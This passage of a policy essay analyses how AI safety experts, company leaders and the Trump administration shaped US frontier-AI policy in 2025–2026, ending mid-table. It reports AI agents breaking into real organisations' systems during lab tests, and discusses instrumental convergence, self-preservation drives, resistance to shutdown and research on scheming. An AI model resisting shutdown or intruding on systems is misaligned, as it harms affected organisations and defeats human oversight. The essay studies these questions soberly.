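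Politicians also have their own reasons for favouring a policy. At the British summit in 2023, Kamala Harris said that the United States wanted to address "the full spectrum of AI risk". At the Paris summit in 2025, JD Vance dismissed AI safety as a topic. Both vice-presidents could have consulted much the same specialists, so the change of government explains the difference far better than a change in expert opinion. Leaders can also use experts to justify a choice they have already made, as Haas accepted.

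### Ways to widen the advice

#### Disclosure of funding

Evidence from other settings suggests that the simplest proposal, that advisers should tell officials who pays them, could backfire if adopted alone. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The people they advised didn't discount the advice enough. A register of funding would therefore help officials more in deciding whom to invite than as a warning at the top of a memo.

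#### In-house staff

Permanent staff can ask for a second opinion, and they don't need a grant renewed by a foundation that cares about the answer. The former Office of Technology Assessment also helped members of Congress see what they were turning down, because its reports usually set out several policy options with their likely effects and recommended none of them.

No study seems to have compared the AI policies that well-staffed and poorly staffed legislatures consider. Britain's institute has plenty of expert staff, but ministers decide what it studies. In-house experts make a government less dependent on outsiders, but they don't necessarily lead it to consider a wider range of policies.

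#### Mixed panels

Pi, Turkay and Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2025), in *Interactive AI and Human Behavior*, brought together 13 people in Britain to discuss AI systems that build long-term relationships with their users. Five were senior university researchers, four came from regulators, and four came from think tanks, civil society and the private sector. The group raised dangers that seldom come up in debates about frontier models, such as emotional dependence and the gradual loss of independence.

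Participants disagreed little, however, and Pi and colleagues give two likely reasons. They had asked for general challenges rather than predictions of specific harms, and most participants worked on AI safety or critical theory, while few built AI tools. The panelists' employers varied more than their outlooks. One researcher in the safety community has suggested a stricter standard for choosing guests, based on whether each school of thought has sent its sharpest critics of the majority view.

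#### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, chosen by lot, who hear from experts and make recommendations. In 2017, Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended making abortion widely available, which went further than many politicians had thought voters would accept. The following year, about two-thirds of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban. This is a clear case of citizens correcting a mistaken judgement about political feasibility.

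France had a more disappointing experience when its government weakened or dropped many of the 149 proposals that a climate convention of 150 citizens made in 2020. An assembly on frontier AI would have another difficulty, because its members would know little about the technology and depend on whoever chose the expert witnesses. If the witnesses all came from one network, the assembly might make that network's assumptions appear to have public support.

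#### Recorded dissent

Bommasani, who was also the first-named author of California's expert report, recommends learning from the IPCC. Governments and organisations nominate its authors, and a bureau selects them for expertise while balancing regions, institutions and disciplines. The authors try to agree through discussion, without voting. If they can't, they use fixed terms for degrees of uncertainty and can describe rival interpretations or attach dissenting comments.

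These rules let readers see disagreements that the authors noticed, but they are less good at exposing an assumption that everyone shares. The IPCC had similar rules when carbon removal became common in its climate scenarios, yet many of its authors on mitigation had trained at the same few universities.

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, offered almost the opposite advice. They feared that if people worried about near-term harms and people worried about long-term harms fought over policymakers' attention, officials would treat them all as interest groups. They proposed an "incompletely theorized agreement", a term from constitutional law for a deal between people who support the same measure for different reasons. Both groups could back audits, one to catch discrimination and the other to catch dangerous capabilities, without settling which matters more.

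Such agreements probably make both groups more influential. But if both endorse audits and keep quiet about everything else, officials won't hear about the more ambitious policies that each group would have proposed alone. It would be better for the groups to publish their disagreements alongside the joint proposal.

#### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the 2023 British summit commissioned an international report on the safety of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio led a group of 96 experts, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. They published the first full edition in early 2025. Bommasani considers it the best available summary of the evidence for AI policy.

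Having so many nominating bodies makes it harder for any one network to decide what counts as fact. But the report summarises evidence and doesn't recommend policies, so it can widen the list of options only indirectly. The summit had also settled its subject in advance, which leaves little room for questions about who should own the models.

#### A consensus process run by a conference

Bommasani wants NeurIPS, the leading conference on machine learning, to help researchers work out what they agree on. More than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024, and the conference received over 25,000 papers in 2025, so it could consult far more people than any advisory board. He proposes starting with small trials and has no results yet.

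The conference's links with industry are the main weakness. Bommasani acknowledges that AI companies help fund it and that their employees are prominent among its leaders and attendees. He thinks NeurIPS can manage this much as it manages conflicts of interest in reviewing papers. A reviewer who works for Google can pass a Google paper to somebody else, but everyone who works for an AI developer has a conflict over whether to regulate AI developers. Excluding them all would remove much of the expertise that makes NeurIPS attractive.

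A poll of machine learning researchers would also leave out most of the economists, lawyers and labour specialists whose proposals are missing from the surveys. Bommasani warns that running several consensus processes at once could split the field. But a lawyers' panel that disagreed with NeurIPS researchers could be useful to a government that wants to know what its usual advisers have overlooked.

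## Who decided what was feasible in 2025 and 2026?

American politics in 2025 and 2026 is a rough test of how much expert networks matter. The AI safety community lost most of its access to the White House in January 2025, and the next year a series of alarming events made its warnings look more plausible. If what seems feasible depends on access, federal policy should have moved away from the community's ideas and stayed away, but if it depends on events, policy should have moved back toward those ideas.

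### A window too small

In political science, a policy window is a short period when officials are unusually ready to act on a problem. In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, Leicht (2024) argued that ChatGPT had opened one for groups worried about frontier AI, but that they had attempted too much while it was open. California's SB 1047 had failed and left behind an organised opposition. Biden's executive order looked unlikely to last, and the EU's AI Act had used up a lot of goodwill. Leicht, who worked on AI policy at a think tank and took the risks seriously, doubted that the campaigning had made comprehensive safety laws by 2028 much more likely.

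He thought the groups had asked for rules about systems that did not yet exist, which would give companies immediate paperwork without noticeably improving voters' lives. Some officials also left meetings with an exaggerated idea of how soon AI would help people make pathogens. When later evidence suggested that the current risk was limited, advocates who had stressed it lost credibility.

Advocates' alliances also exposed them to criticism. In California, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed SB 1047, so opponents could describe the bill as an attempt by threatened workers to slow AI down. When advocates instead backed the tests that leading developers favoured, critics accused them of helping those developers shut out competitors.

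Leicht would have put the effort into government testing institutes, which met little resistance, and left most of the fight over binding rules until the dangers were more tangible. He conceded that this advice is less persuasive if AI becomes dangerous suddenly. The dangers became more tangible in 2026, so that year is a fair test of his argument.

### The 2025 reversal

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. The Week's *AI*, a digest of press comment from May 2026, attributes this to the advice of David Sacks, a venture capitalist whom Trump had made his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. It also attributes looser chip export controls and threats to sue states that regulated AI to Sacks's advice.

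The push to override state laws went less smoothly, and Congress refused even though Sacks had about the best access an adviser can have. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws in a budget bill, but in July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, but California and New York kept theirs.

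The state laws also complicate Leicht's advice. On his own, a new president could cancel Biden's order but not a state statute, so binding rules proved harder to undo than Leicht might have expected.

### The network for fast development

Sacks belonged to a loose network of investors, executives and officials who wanted light federal rules. Some of the network's ties are well documented, though nobody has mapped them as researchers have mapped co-authorship among safety researchers. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a Wall Street Journal report that relied largely on unnamed officials, described several of these ties. Sacks's firm owned stakes in Elon Musk's SpaceX and in many AI start-ups, and he had earlier invested in Meta. Ethics officials made the firm sell some, but not all, of its AI holdings. Some of his colleagues privately looked into whether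 he could profit from blocking regulation, but the report does not say that they found anything.

The network tried to influence elections mainly through Leading the Future, a group of super PACs (committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections). The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed it. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reported that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $116 million during the election cycle and Brockman and his wife gave $50 million, both mainly to Republicans.

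Supporters of stricter rules also had plenty of money. Public First, which Anthropic helped fund, spent more than $63 million on the 2026 midterms, while Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. In a New York primary in June, Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, the architect of the state's AI law. Bores lost, even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him.

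The two sides also disagreed about what was feasible. Sacks said existing laws on product liability and fraud were largely sufficient for AI models. His allies argued that any slowdown would hand the lead to China, and Leading the Future wanted a single national framework to replace state laws. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* describes the national framework as a key dispute between the rival committees.

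After the election, Leading the Future's spokesman said that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate" and told the group's supporters to build a broad coalition. Rob Wiblin, who wants strong regulation, accepts that threshold but thinks an AI bill could probably reach it. Whether a bill can get 60 votes depends partly on how many senators expect Leading the Future to spend money against them, so the spokesman was forecasting something his own group could influence.

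### Mythos and the order on model review

In spring 2026 Anthropic previewed Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. A senior official called it a "red flashing light", and the White House held calls about it around the clock for days. By early May officials were considering a formal government review of new models before release. Commentators quoted in The Week gave three reasons for the change: Mythos had frightened the national security agencies, other countries were writing their own rules, and Sacks had left his post in March.

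The third reason soon looked doubtful. White House staff had spent months negotiating the order and had consulted a range of executives, but Trump scrapped it in May. Susie Wiles, his chief of staff, told others that Sacks had changed his mind in a last-minute call. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent feared that AI-led cyberattacks could wreck the banking system, and he and Wiles pressed Trump to sign something. In June, Trump signed the shorter voluntary version.

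This is better evidence of influence than almost anything in the records about the safety community. A draft existed before the call, the president dropped it afterwards, and the final text was weaker. But the account comes from people who lost the argument, and Trump had often made the reported objection himself, that the order would hinder American firms competing with China. Sacks may have changed Trump's mind or only reminded him of a view he already held. The call also did not narrow the options officials considered, since they had studied the longer review for months before Trump rejected it.

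Leicht had worried that the AI safety community's early warnings would make officials disbelieve later ones. Wiles and Bessent, neither of whom had risen through that community, believed the later warnings once they had a model to look at.

### How a slowdown became a company proposal

In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents in their tests had broken into the systems of real organisations. On 28 July, about 1,300 employees of the leading American laboratories published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in which they asked the government to slow automated AI development, where AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. The Stanford Review, a conservative student paper, noted that two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, had given the letter organisational support.

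On 12 September Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, urging the government and the laboratories to coordinate to limit the speed of development. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it within hours. Most commentators had dismissed the 2023 pause letter as unrealistic, but now the heads of several companies that would have to slow down were asking for something similar.

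What they asked for was milder, however.

| Date | Who proposed it | What would slow down |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Future of Life Institute and signatories | All training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, for at least six months |
| July 2026 | About 1,300 laboratory employees | Automated AI development, through government action |
| September 2026 | Amodei, with support from Altman, Musk and Hassabis | The overall rate of development, through coordination |
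| November 2026 | Amodei | The use of new models to improve later ones, under a legal "speed limit" |
| November 2026 | Altman and Brockman | How far AI may exceed human intelligence, under flexible limits |

Amodei set out the legal speed limit in a second essay on 30 November. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, called it the essay's most novel idea. Amodei also said Anthropic would delay the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would extend the delay if it was unhappy with its progress on security. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), dozens of engineers had already moved from improving capabilities to safety and compliance, and more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller experiments continued, so the delay sets Anthropic back far less than the 2023 letter would have set back every laboratory.

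Amodei wanted federal law to require companies to assess risks before each training run and before release. Government agencies or licensed auditors would test the models, and a regulator could ban the release of any that were too dangerous. This was close to the licensing that had failed in 2023. He said voluntary measures were not enough because only a law could make everyone comply.

#### Would China overtake?

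Trump's main objection to slowing down was that China would take the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* tried to assess whether it would. It estimates that Chinese developers are about six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American work. They use American models' answers and published research, and they avoid approaches that American firms have already found to fail or cost too much.

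Suppose a Chinese laboratory gains six months by learning from American models. If American firms hold each new model back for an extra six months, the Chinese laboratory also waits six months longer to learn from it, and the gap may change little. According to the analysis, limits on computing power would likely reduce the American lead more, though probably not eliminate it. The analysis also distinguishes delayed release from a true slowdown, since a laboratory can keep improving a model it hasn't released.

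The estimates depend on how much Chinese progress comes from following, which is hard to observe from outside. Still, they replace the flat claim that slowing down is impossible with a question about months, which is how Majone wanted analysts to treat political feasibility. The article credits earlier work on slowing development to the AI Futures Project, the research organisation Forethought, and Leicht, who by then worked at the Carnegie Endowment. Leicht had criticised others two years earlier for moving too early, and was now helping to design what they might do next.

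### Trump's refusal and the accord

While the executives publicly agreed with one another, they privately disagreed about who should enforce anything. Hassabis had proposed an industry-funded regulator modelled on the body that oversees American brokers. Many executives supported it, but Zuckerberg, Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang spoke separately to Trump against it, partly because they feared it would concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Trump did not go ahead with it. Musk helped stop this plan in the same weeks that he endorsed a general call for restraint.

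On 14 September, two days after Amodei's first essay, Trump wrote that the only AI regulation the country needed was a "strong and smart president". Hours later he phoned an event where Sacks and Huang were on stage, and Huang held up his phone so the audience could hear Trump say that robots would not be taking over. Trump added, "The whole thing is a hoax" (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). Vice-President JD Vance said that so many AI companies begging for regulation felt "like a bit of a Trojan horse".

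Elsewhere in Washington, people took the proposal seriously. The same day, the Atlantic Council, a mainstream foreign-policy think tank, published *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026), in which its experts assessed the laboratories' commitments.

Trump's compromise came on 29 September, when he and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page. Each company promises to monitor its models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, set up an internal team to check the monitoring, use an independent external auditor, and have a board committee review the results. Trump called this voluntary arrangement "self-policing".

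The accord names much the same dangers that specialists had brought to Britain's summit in 2023, and its audits resemble those that nearly every expert in that year's survey had endorsed. So policy still reflected the safety community's list of problems after the community lost its access to the president, but not its stronger remedies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists deadlines that the signatories agreed to on 3 December. They would hire auditors by the end of the year, and by 31 January 2027 they would have minimum internal standards and aim to hold the first board reviews. The accord sets no penalty for missing a deadline.

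### Who studies the risks, and who tests the models?

In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and gave it 120 days to report. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its members include Vance and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, while Sacks takes part from outside. Under its reported charter, the force is to examine whether laboratories should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches, and what harm excessive regulation might do. Democrats in Congress objected that a task force was no substitute for enforceable rules.

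RedState, a conservative website, reported in *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) that the group used its first meeting to ask the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology to examine three kinds of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models. Sacks, whose call reportedly ended the May order, had become co-chair of that council when he left his earlier post. He would therefore help oversee the study of whether the country needs something like that order.

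The government's own testers were in a weak position. The administration had renamed Biden's AI Safety Institute twice, and by October it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is formally part of the Commerce Department, but Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of its senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Trump's science adviser and his national cyber director. In November, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* cited two former officials who said the administration had asked CAISSI staff to report informally to a White House office.

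Critics feared that political appointees could alter or suppress test results to suit the industry. Others thought the move might bring the centre more attention and money, both of which it needs. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It had no permanent director after one lasted only days and the next a few months, and it had stopped publishing its assessments of models. OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more support.

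CAISI's record offers little support for Leicht's preferred strategy. Testing institutes were easier to create than laws, and the American one survived a change of president, but a government can keep an institute open while leaving it without a leader or a public voice. Britain's institute did much better, though British politics explains the difference more easily than the institute's design does.

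On 6 November, days after the Republicans lost control of Congress, Trump named Stephen Miller to replace Wiles as chief of staff (Whisnant, 2026, *Stephen Miller takes over Trump White House as Susie Wiles shifts roles*). Supporters of closer oversight lost the official best placed to argue their case, for reasons that may have had nothing to do with AI.

### The campaign against effective altruism

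In mid-September, officials began to attack effective altruism by name. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Hegseth accused the movement of trying to "strong arm the United States military into submission", and his under-secretary Emil Michael called its ideology "dangerous". Sacks described organisations linked to the movement as a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Gold (2026) reported in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy.

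A memo then circulated in the White House claiming that the movement "built the AI-doom pipeline" and preferred "foreigners over citizens". Its section on Anthropic named Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who built the network. *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that the memo also discussed abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds, but did not directly tie them to Dario Amodei. The memo's author was a political adviser to Trump who did not work for the White House, so it is better evidence of how Trump's allies planned to fight than of government policy. Some Democrats and Silicon Valley investors also dislike the movement.

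In *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026) saw the campaign against effective altruism as an attempt to discredit wider worry about AI before it led to legislation. The movement was an easy target. In a 2024 survey of its members, about 70% leaned left, 69% were men and 75% were white.

#### What the records show

Some of the allegations are true. Donors close to effective altruism fund much of the independent AI safety field. *Time* found that Anthropic's early staff and funders had deep ties to the movement, and the family connections are public. Anthropic money also reached campaigners for stricter AI rules through Public First. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026), in the conservative Washington Examiner, claimed more broadly that Anthropic's allies backed organisations that warn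 about AI. An official who hears from several such groups has good reason to ask how many of them are separate sources.

The Stanford Review went much further, claiming that effective altruists had planned the summer's events to win public support for a slowdown. Its evidence is a long list of grants, former jobs, forum accounts, marriages and past relationships. Page Hedley, who helps lead Guidelight, had been a director at the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy and had spoken at an effective altruism conference in 2016. The evaluation non-profit METR and Redwood Research, which published the first independent investigation of the July break-in, share funders and old friends with many of the people who demanded action afterwards.

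Such ties would let people coordinate, but they don't show that anybody did. In a field of a few hundred specialists, almost any two organisations have a former colleague in common. One of the Review's links is a job at the Roots of Progress Institute, which promotes technological progress and so seems unlikely to be part of a plot against it. The paper also describes the break-in as a standalone incident, so any plan would have depended on an accident that the planners could not predict.

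Its best evidence concerns Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned in September and posted a warning on X. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before the post appeared. His account was less than a week old and had no followers, yet within 15 minutes three accounts had shared the post, including those of Encode AI's general counsel and a well-known AI forecaster. Coxon had clearly arranged publicity in advance, and some campaigners probably knew what was coming, which is normal for an announcement accompanied by a newspaper interview. This does not show whether the same people organised the employees' letter in July or Amodei's essay.

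#### How the movement replied

Anthropic's leaders distanced themselves from the movement. Daniela Amodei had already said in 2025 that she didn't identify with the term. The movement's organisers mostly tried to explain themselves. Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that its ideas were "just strange enough" that people could honestly misread them, and that more scrutiny was a chance to be open. He said it was false to equate the movement with AI safety, because global health and development had for years received much more of its money. Sjir Hoeijmakers of the charity platform Giving What We Can thought it was good that the movement had no leader, even if its side of the story sometimes went untold.

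These replies answer the charge that effective altruism is a cult or a cartel with someone in command, but not the narrower complaint that a few donors can influence which AI policies get worked out in detail. Donors can have that influence without giving orders, whatever share of the money goes to malaria.

### Four explanations for the change

Experts supplied the content of the slowdown proposals. When Amodei wanted audits, outside evaluators and tests for biological and cyber risks, he could draw on years of work by non-profits, some of it written by people who had worked at his company. Nadav Brandes, a geneticist who attended an effective altruism conference in October, told AFP that without those pioneers nobody would take the issue very seriously. But expertise does not explain the timing well, because specialists had made much the same arguments since 2023, and company heads backed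 the idea only after the specialists had lost much of their access to the White House.

The incidents fit the timing far better. Mythos came shortly before the proposed review, and the July break-ins came shortly before the employees' letter. The incidents also explain why officials such as Bessent grew worried without belonging to any expert network. But they explain the choice of remedy much less well. After the same events, Amodei proposed a slowdown, Hassabis proposed a regulator, and Sacks proposed nothing new, on the grounds that "It is the responsibility of these companies to maintain control of their products." Somebody had to argue that the break-ins called for slower development and not just better security, and Trump rejected that argument after hearing it.

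Company interests explain the form of the proposals, but they predict the companies' behaviour less well than they seem to. A laboratory that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, so it has a commercial reason to want a law that slows everyone. Established firms can also afford auditors more easily than newcomers can. Vance's suspicion was therefore reasonable, though whether this amounts to regulatory capture is a separate question. But Meta, Nvidia and Anthropic wanted different things, even though all three stood to lose from strict rules or gain from vague ones. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, and 11 days later it announced a delay to its next model, which was unlikely to please new shareholders. Profits also do not explain why 1,300 employees signed a letter. OpenAI's staff objected so strongly to the campaign against Bores that Brockman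 withdrew a planned $25 million gift to Leading the Future.

Public opinion made the proposals safer for politicians to support. In an NBC exit poll on election day, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, from the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news service, reported that 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their decision. White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) reported that AI and cryptocurrency committees backed the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. Before the vote, Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) had reported that AI committees were changing tactics in response to the backlash. In Florida, Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who then supported state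 AI rules that its funders opposed.

Even so, voters were not mainly asking for slower training runs. Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that much of their anger was about data centres, and according to NDTV Profit, 43 cities voted to restrict them. A resident who wants a data centre built somewhere else may have no opinion on how fast AI should improve itself. Polls had also shown support for a six-month pause as early as 2023, but that support persuaded neither the companies nor the White House at the time. Public opinion didn't move Trump either. He defended data centres despite his advisers' warnings and dismissed the fear of AI as a hoax.

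His refusal limited what any of these pressures could achieve in Washington. In January 2027 the Democrats take control of both houses of Congress, where they can hold hearings and demand documents from AI companies without his agreement. To pass a law that slows AI development, they will need his signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

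## Is "epistemic community" the right description?

By late 2026 the AI safety community had lost most of its access to the White House, yet company heads and officials were still using its vocabulary and some of its proposals. Haas's theory would attribute this to the community's expertise, since officials faced a problem they did not understand and turned to people who did. Critics prefer other explanations, such as corporate lobbying or a political faction with rich donors. Which explanation is right affects what a government could do. If it relied on these specialists because it knew too little, it could hire its own, but hiring would do much less to stop companies from getting the rules they want.

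Haas's conditions for an epistemic community are recognised expertise and shared values, causal beliefs, standards of validity and a policy project. The AI safety community meets some of these conditions much better than others.

### Values and a policy project

Shared values are the easiest condition to meet. Most members believe that even a modest chance of human extinction justifies a lot of work to prevent it. But this belief does not clearly set them apart. Although AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit, mainly studies present harms, its *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) expresses a similar concern for long-term risks and for evidence. AlgorithmWatch objects to how much attention "superintelligence" gets when existing models already need governing.

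The field's boundary is also unclear. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that the simplest definition, any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, is in tension with how safety researchers and organisations talk about their own work. Under that definition, someone who studies biased hiring software works on AI safety, though most people would place her in the AI ethics community.

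In general terms, members also share a policy project. They want governments to find out which frontier models are dangerous and make developers act on the findings, but they disagree about what developers should have to do. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) write in *The Stories We Govern By* that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, wants an international "off switch" for advanced AI. Many other members work on tests and safety frameworks that assume development will continue. This disagreement doesn't disqualify them as an epistemic community, since the arms control strategists had factions too.

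### Causal beliefs

The ozone scientists Haas studied agreed that chlorofluorocarbons destroy ozone. The nearest equivalent mechanism in AI safety is instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to keep itself running and gain control of resources. If that is right, a system could resist being switched off even if nobody designed it to.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of AI experts, who rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 responded. The table gives the average ratings for five of the statements.

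| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

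The safety researchers differed sharply from the others about how serious the risk is and whether an off switch would work. They differed much less about self-preservation, although it is one of the main reasons for thinking an off switch might fail. This suggests that they agree more firmly on the conclusion than on the mechanism, which counts against calling them an epistemic community.

The sample is too small to settle the matter. Only seven safety researchers appear to have rated these statements (a mean of 4.71, for instance, is 33 ÷ 7), and most of those surveyed came from a single fellowship in Cambridge. Field also doesn't report how much the safety researchers differed among themselves.

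Field's results are better evidence about AI experts in general. He found two clusters of belief, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. He suggests that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity, since 63% of respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence. But familiarity with the idea correlated only weakly (−0.23) with the view that the risks are overstated, accounting for about 5% of the variation. People who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it, which could explain some of the correlation. When Field gave respondents short passages to read, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell about the dangers, their opinions barely changed.

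Prominent members of the community also disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites guesses of about 50% from Paul Christiano and almost 100% from Yudkowsky. People can share a causal belief and still give different probabilities, as two doctors can agree that smoking causes cancer but disagree about one patient's chances. But this disagreement affects policy, because someone who thinks disaster is nearly certain if development continues has little reason to want better tests, while someone who puts the chance at 50% may think that tests could help prevent it.

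### Standards of validity

Members of an epistemic community must agree on what counts as good evidence. Aviation engineers share a target of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. AI safety researchers can't set a comparable target because they have no record of past catastrophes to base it on. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that they don't even have a standard method for estimating the probability of an existential catastrophe.

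In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University proposed eight principles for the field. One would require researchers to commission at least one hostile replication of any major safety claim, in which an independent team tries to break the result. In a pilot check of ten alignment papers, he found that nine discussed their limitations seriously, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to make the system fail.

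Navaie did all the coding himself, and because he coded only ten papers, the true share that cite an independent check could be as high as 28%. He also found that all four papers on robustness or deliberate attacks reported worst-case tests, while none of the six on training from human ratings or on models' inner workings did. This suggests that researchers in different parts of the field accept different kinds of evidence, though papers about attacks will naturally include such tests.

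Haas, however, required only that a community share standards, not that the standards be good. This community has some informal ones. According to Transformer, researchers who want to join the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, must first earn "significant trust" from existing members, and a professional job in alignment isn't enough. People who admit colleagues this way must have some common idea of good work. But *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), the paper that compared research on scheming to the old studies of ape language, asks for control conditions, clearer theories and fewer anecdotes. It concludes that current methods can't support strong claims either way about whether models scheme. While specialists still disagree about whether an experiment needs a control group, an official can't safely treat this community's verdict as the whole field's.

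### Authority

Haas also required an epistemic community to have a recognised claim to policy-relevant knowledge in a particular domain. An official might hear three claims at one meeting: that a new model can help a novice make a weapon, that developers should need a licence, and that China would comply with a treaty. Engineers and biologists can test the first. The second depends on administrative law and an agency's capacity, and the third on diplomacy. Skill at building models gives a person no special authority on the last two, but officials may defer to her on all three, as Mittelsteadt complained.

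*The Influence of Epistemic Communities on International Political Negotiations* (2023), a study of space debris talks, reports Haas's view that experts lose authority if their proposals don't follow strictly from their expert knowledge. By that standard, many AI specialists exceed their authority whenever they say what Congress will accept. But the community also includes lawyers and governance researchers, who have a better claim to advise on licences. The arms control strategists also combined several disciplines, and officials still listened to them.

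People also disagree about who the technical experts are. Field found that safety researchers knew more than other respondents about safety theory but slightly less about ordinary machine learning. An expert at a technical research organisation told Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), that company executives who oppose regulation sometimes argue that real "builders" are not afraid of AI. Officials therefore have to decide who counts as an expert before they can defer to one, and their political sympathies can easily influence that decision.

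### How other writers have used the term

*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) applied Haas's definition to almost everyone working on AI or its effects, including engineers, students and campaigners. Belfield thought these people had strong shared causal beliefs and ideas of validity, but he didn't measure either. Field's two clusters suggest that such a broad group does not share the beliefs that matter most for frontier AI.

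Belfield's examples better fit his other explanation, that AI workers had bargaining power. In April 2018 about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, the company's work for the US Defense Department, and in June Google said it would not renew the contract. Google needed to keep staff who were scarce and could easily find other jobs, but it didn't need experts to explain the project. The same explanation could apply to the laboratory employees' letter of July 2026, which came before their chief executives endorsed a slowdown.

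Belfield also used Cross's conditions to forecast that the community's opportunity would shrink, though not disappear, as the issue became less new and more political. Events in Washington in 2025 fit that forecast well.

In *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* (2019), Maas used the theory to argue from the history of nuclear weapons that organised communities of experts can help bring about arms control. That argument doesn't depend on whether such a community already existed for military AI. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum later recommended Adler's history of arms control because its strategists resembled the effective altruism community. So at least some people in the network have treated the theory as practical advice. This makes the theory harder to test, because people who have read about successful epistemic communities may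 deliberately copy them.

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues) defines an epistemic community as one with clear shared values and methods of producing knowledge. The definition does not require shared causal beliefs, a common policy project or an authoritative claim to expertise, so it can be used to study forum organisers, career advisers and prize-givers, who hold the community together even if no official would consult them. It also allows for members who disagree about how a catastrophe would happen.

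But many groups would meet the looser definition, including the AI ethics community, which has its own values, conferences and research methods. The definition also doesn't imply any particular policy. Researchers can't apply Haas's withdrawal test either, because the test depends on evidence refuting a shared causal belief, and the looser definition doesn't require one. Ahmed and colleagues can therefore show that the community has a distinctive culture without showing that it is an epistemic community in Haas's sense.

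### Rival theories

#### Regulatory capture

Wei and colleagues say regulatory capture occurs when industry influence produces a policy against the public interest. In January and February 2024, they held 17 interviews with policy experts about how AI companies influence American policy. The table lists the channels that came up most often.

| Channel | Interviews | Example |
|---|---|---|
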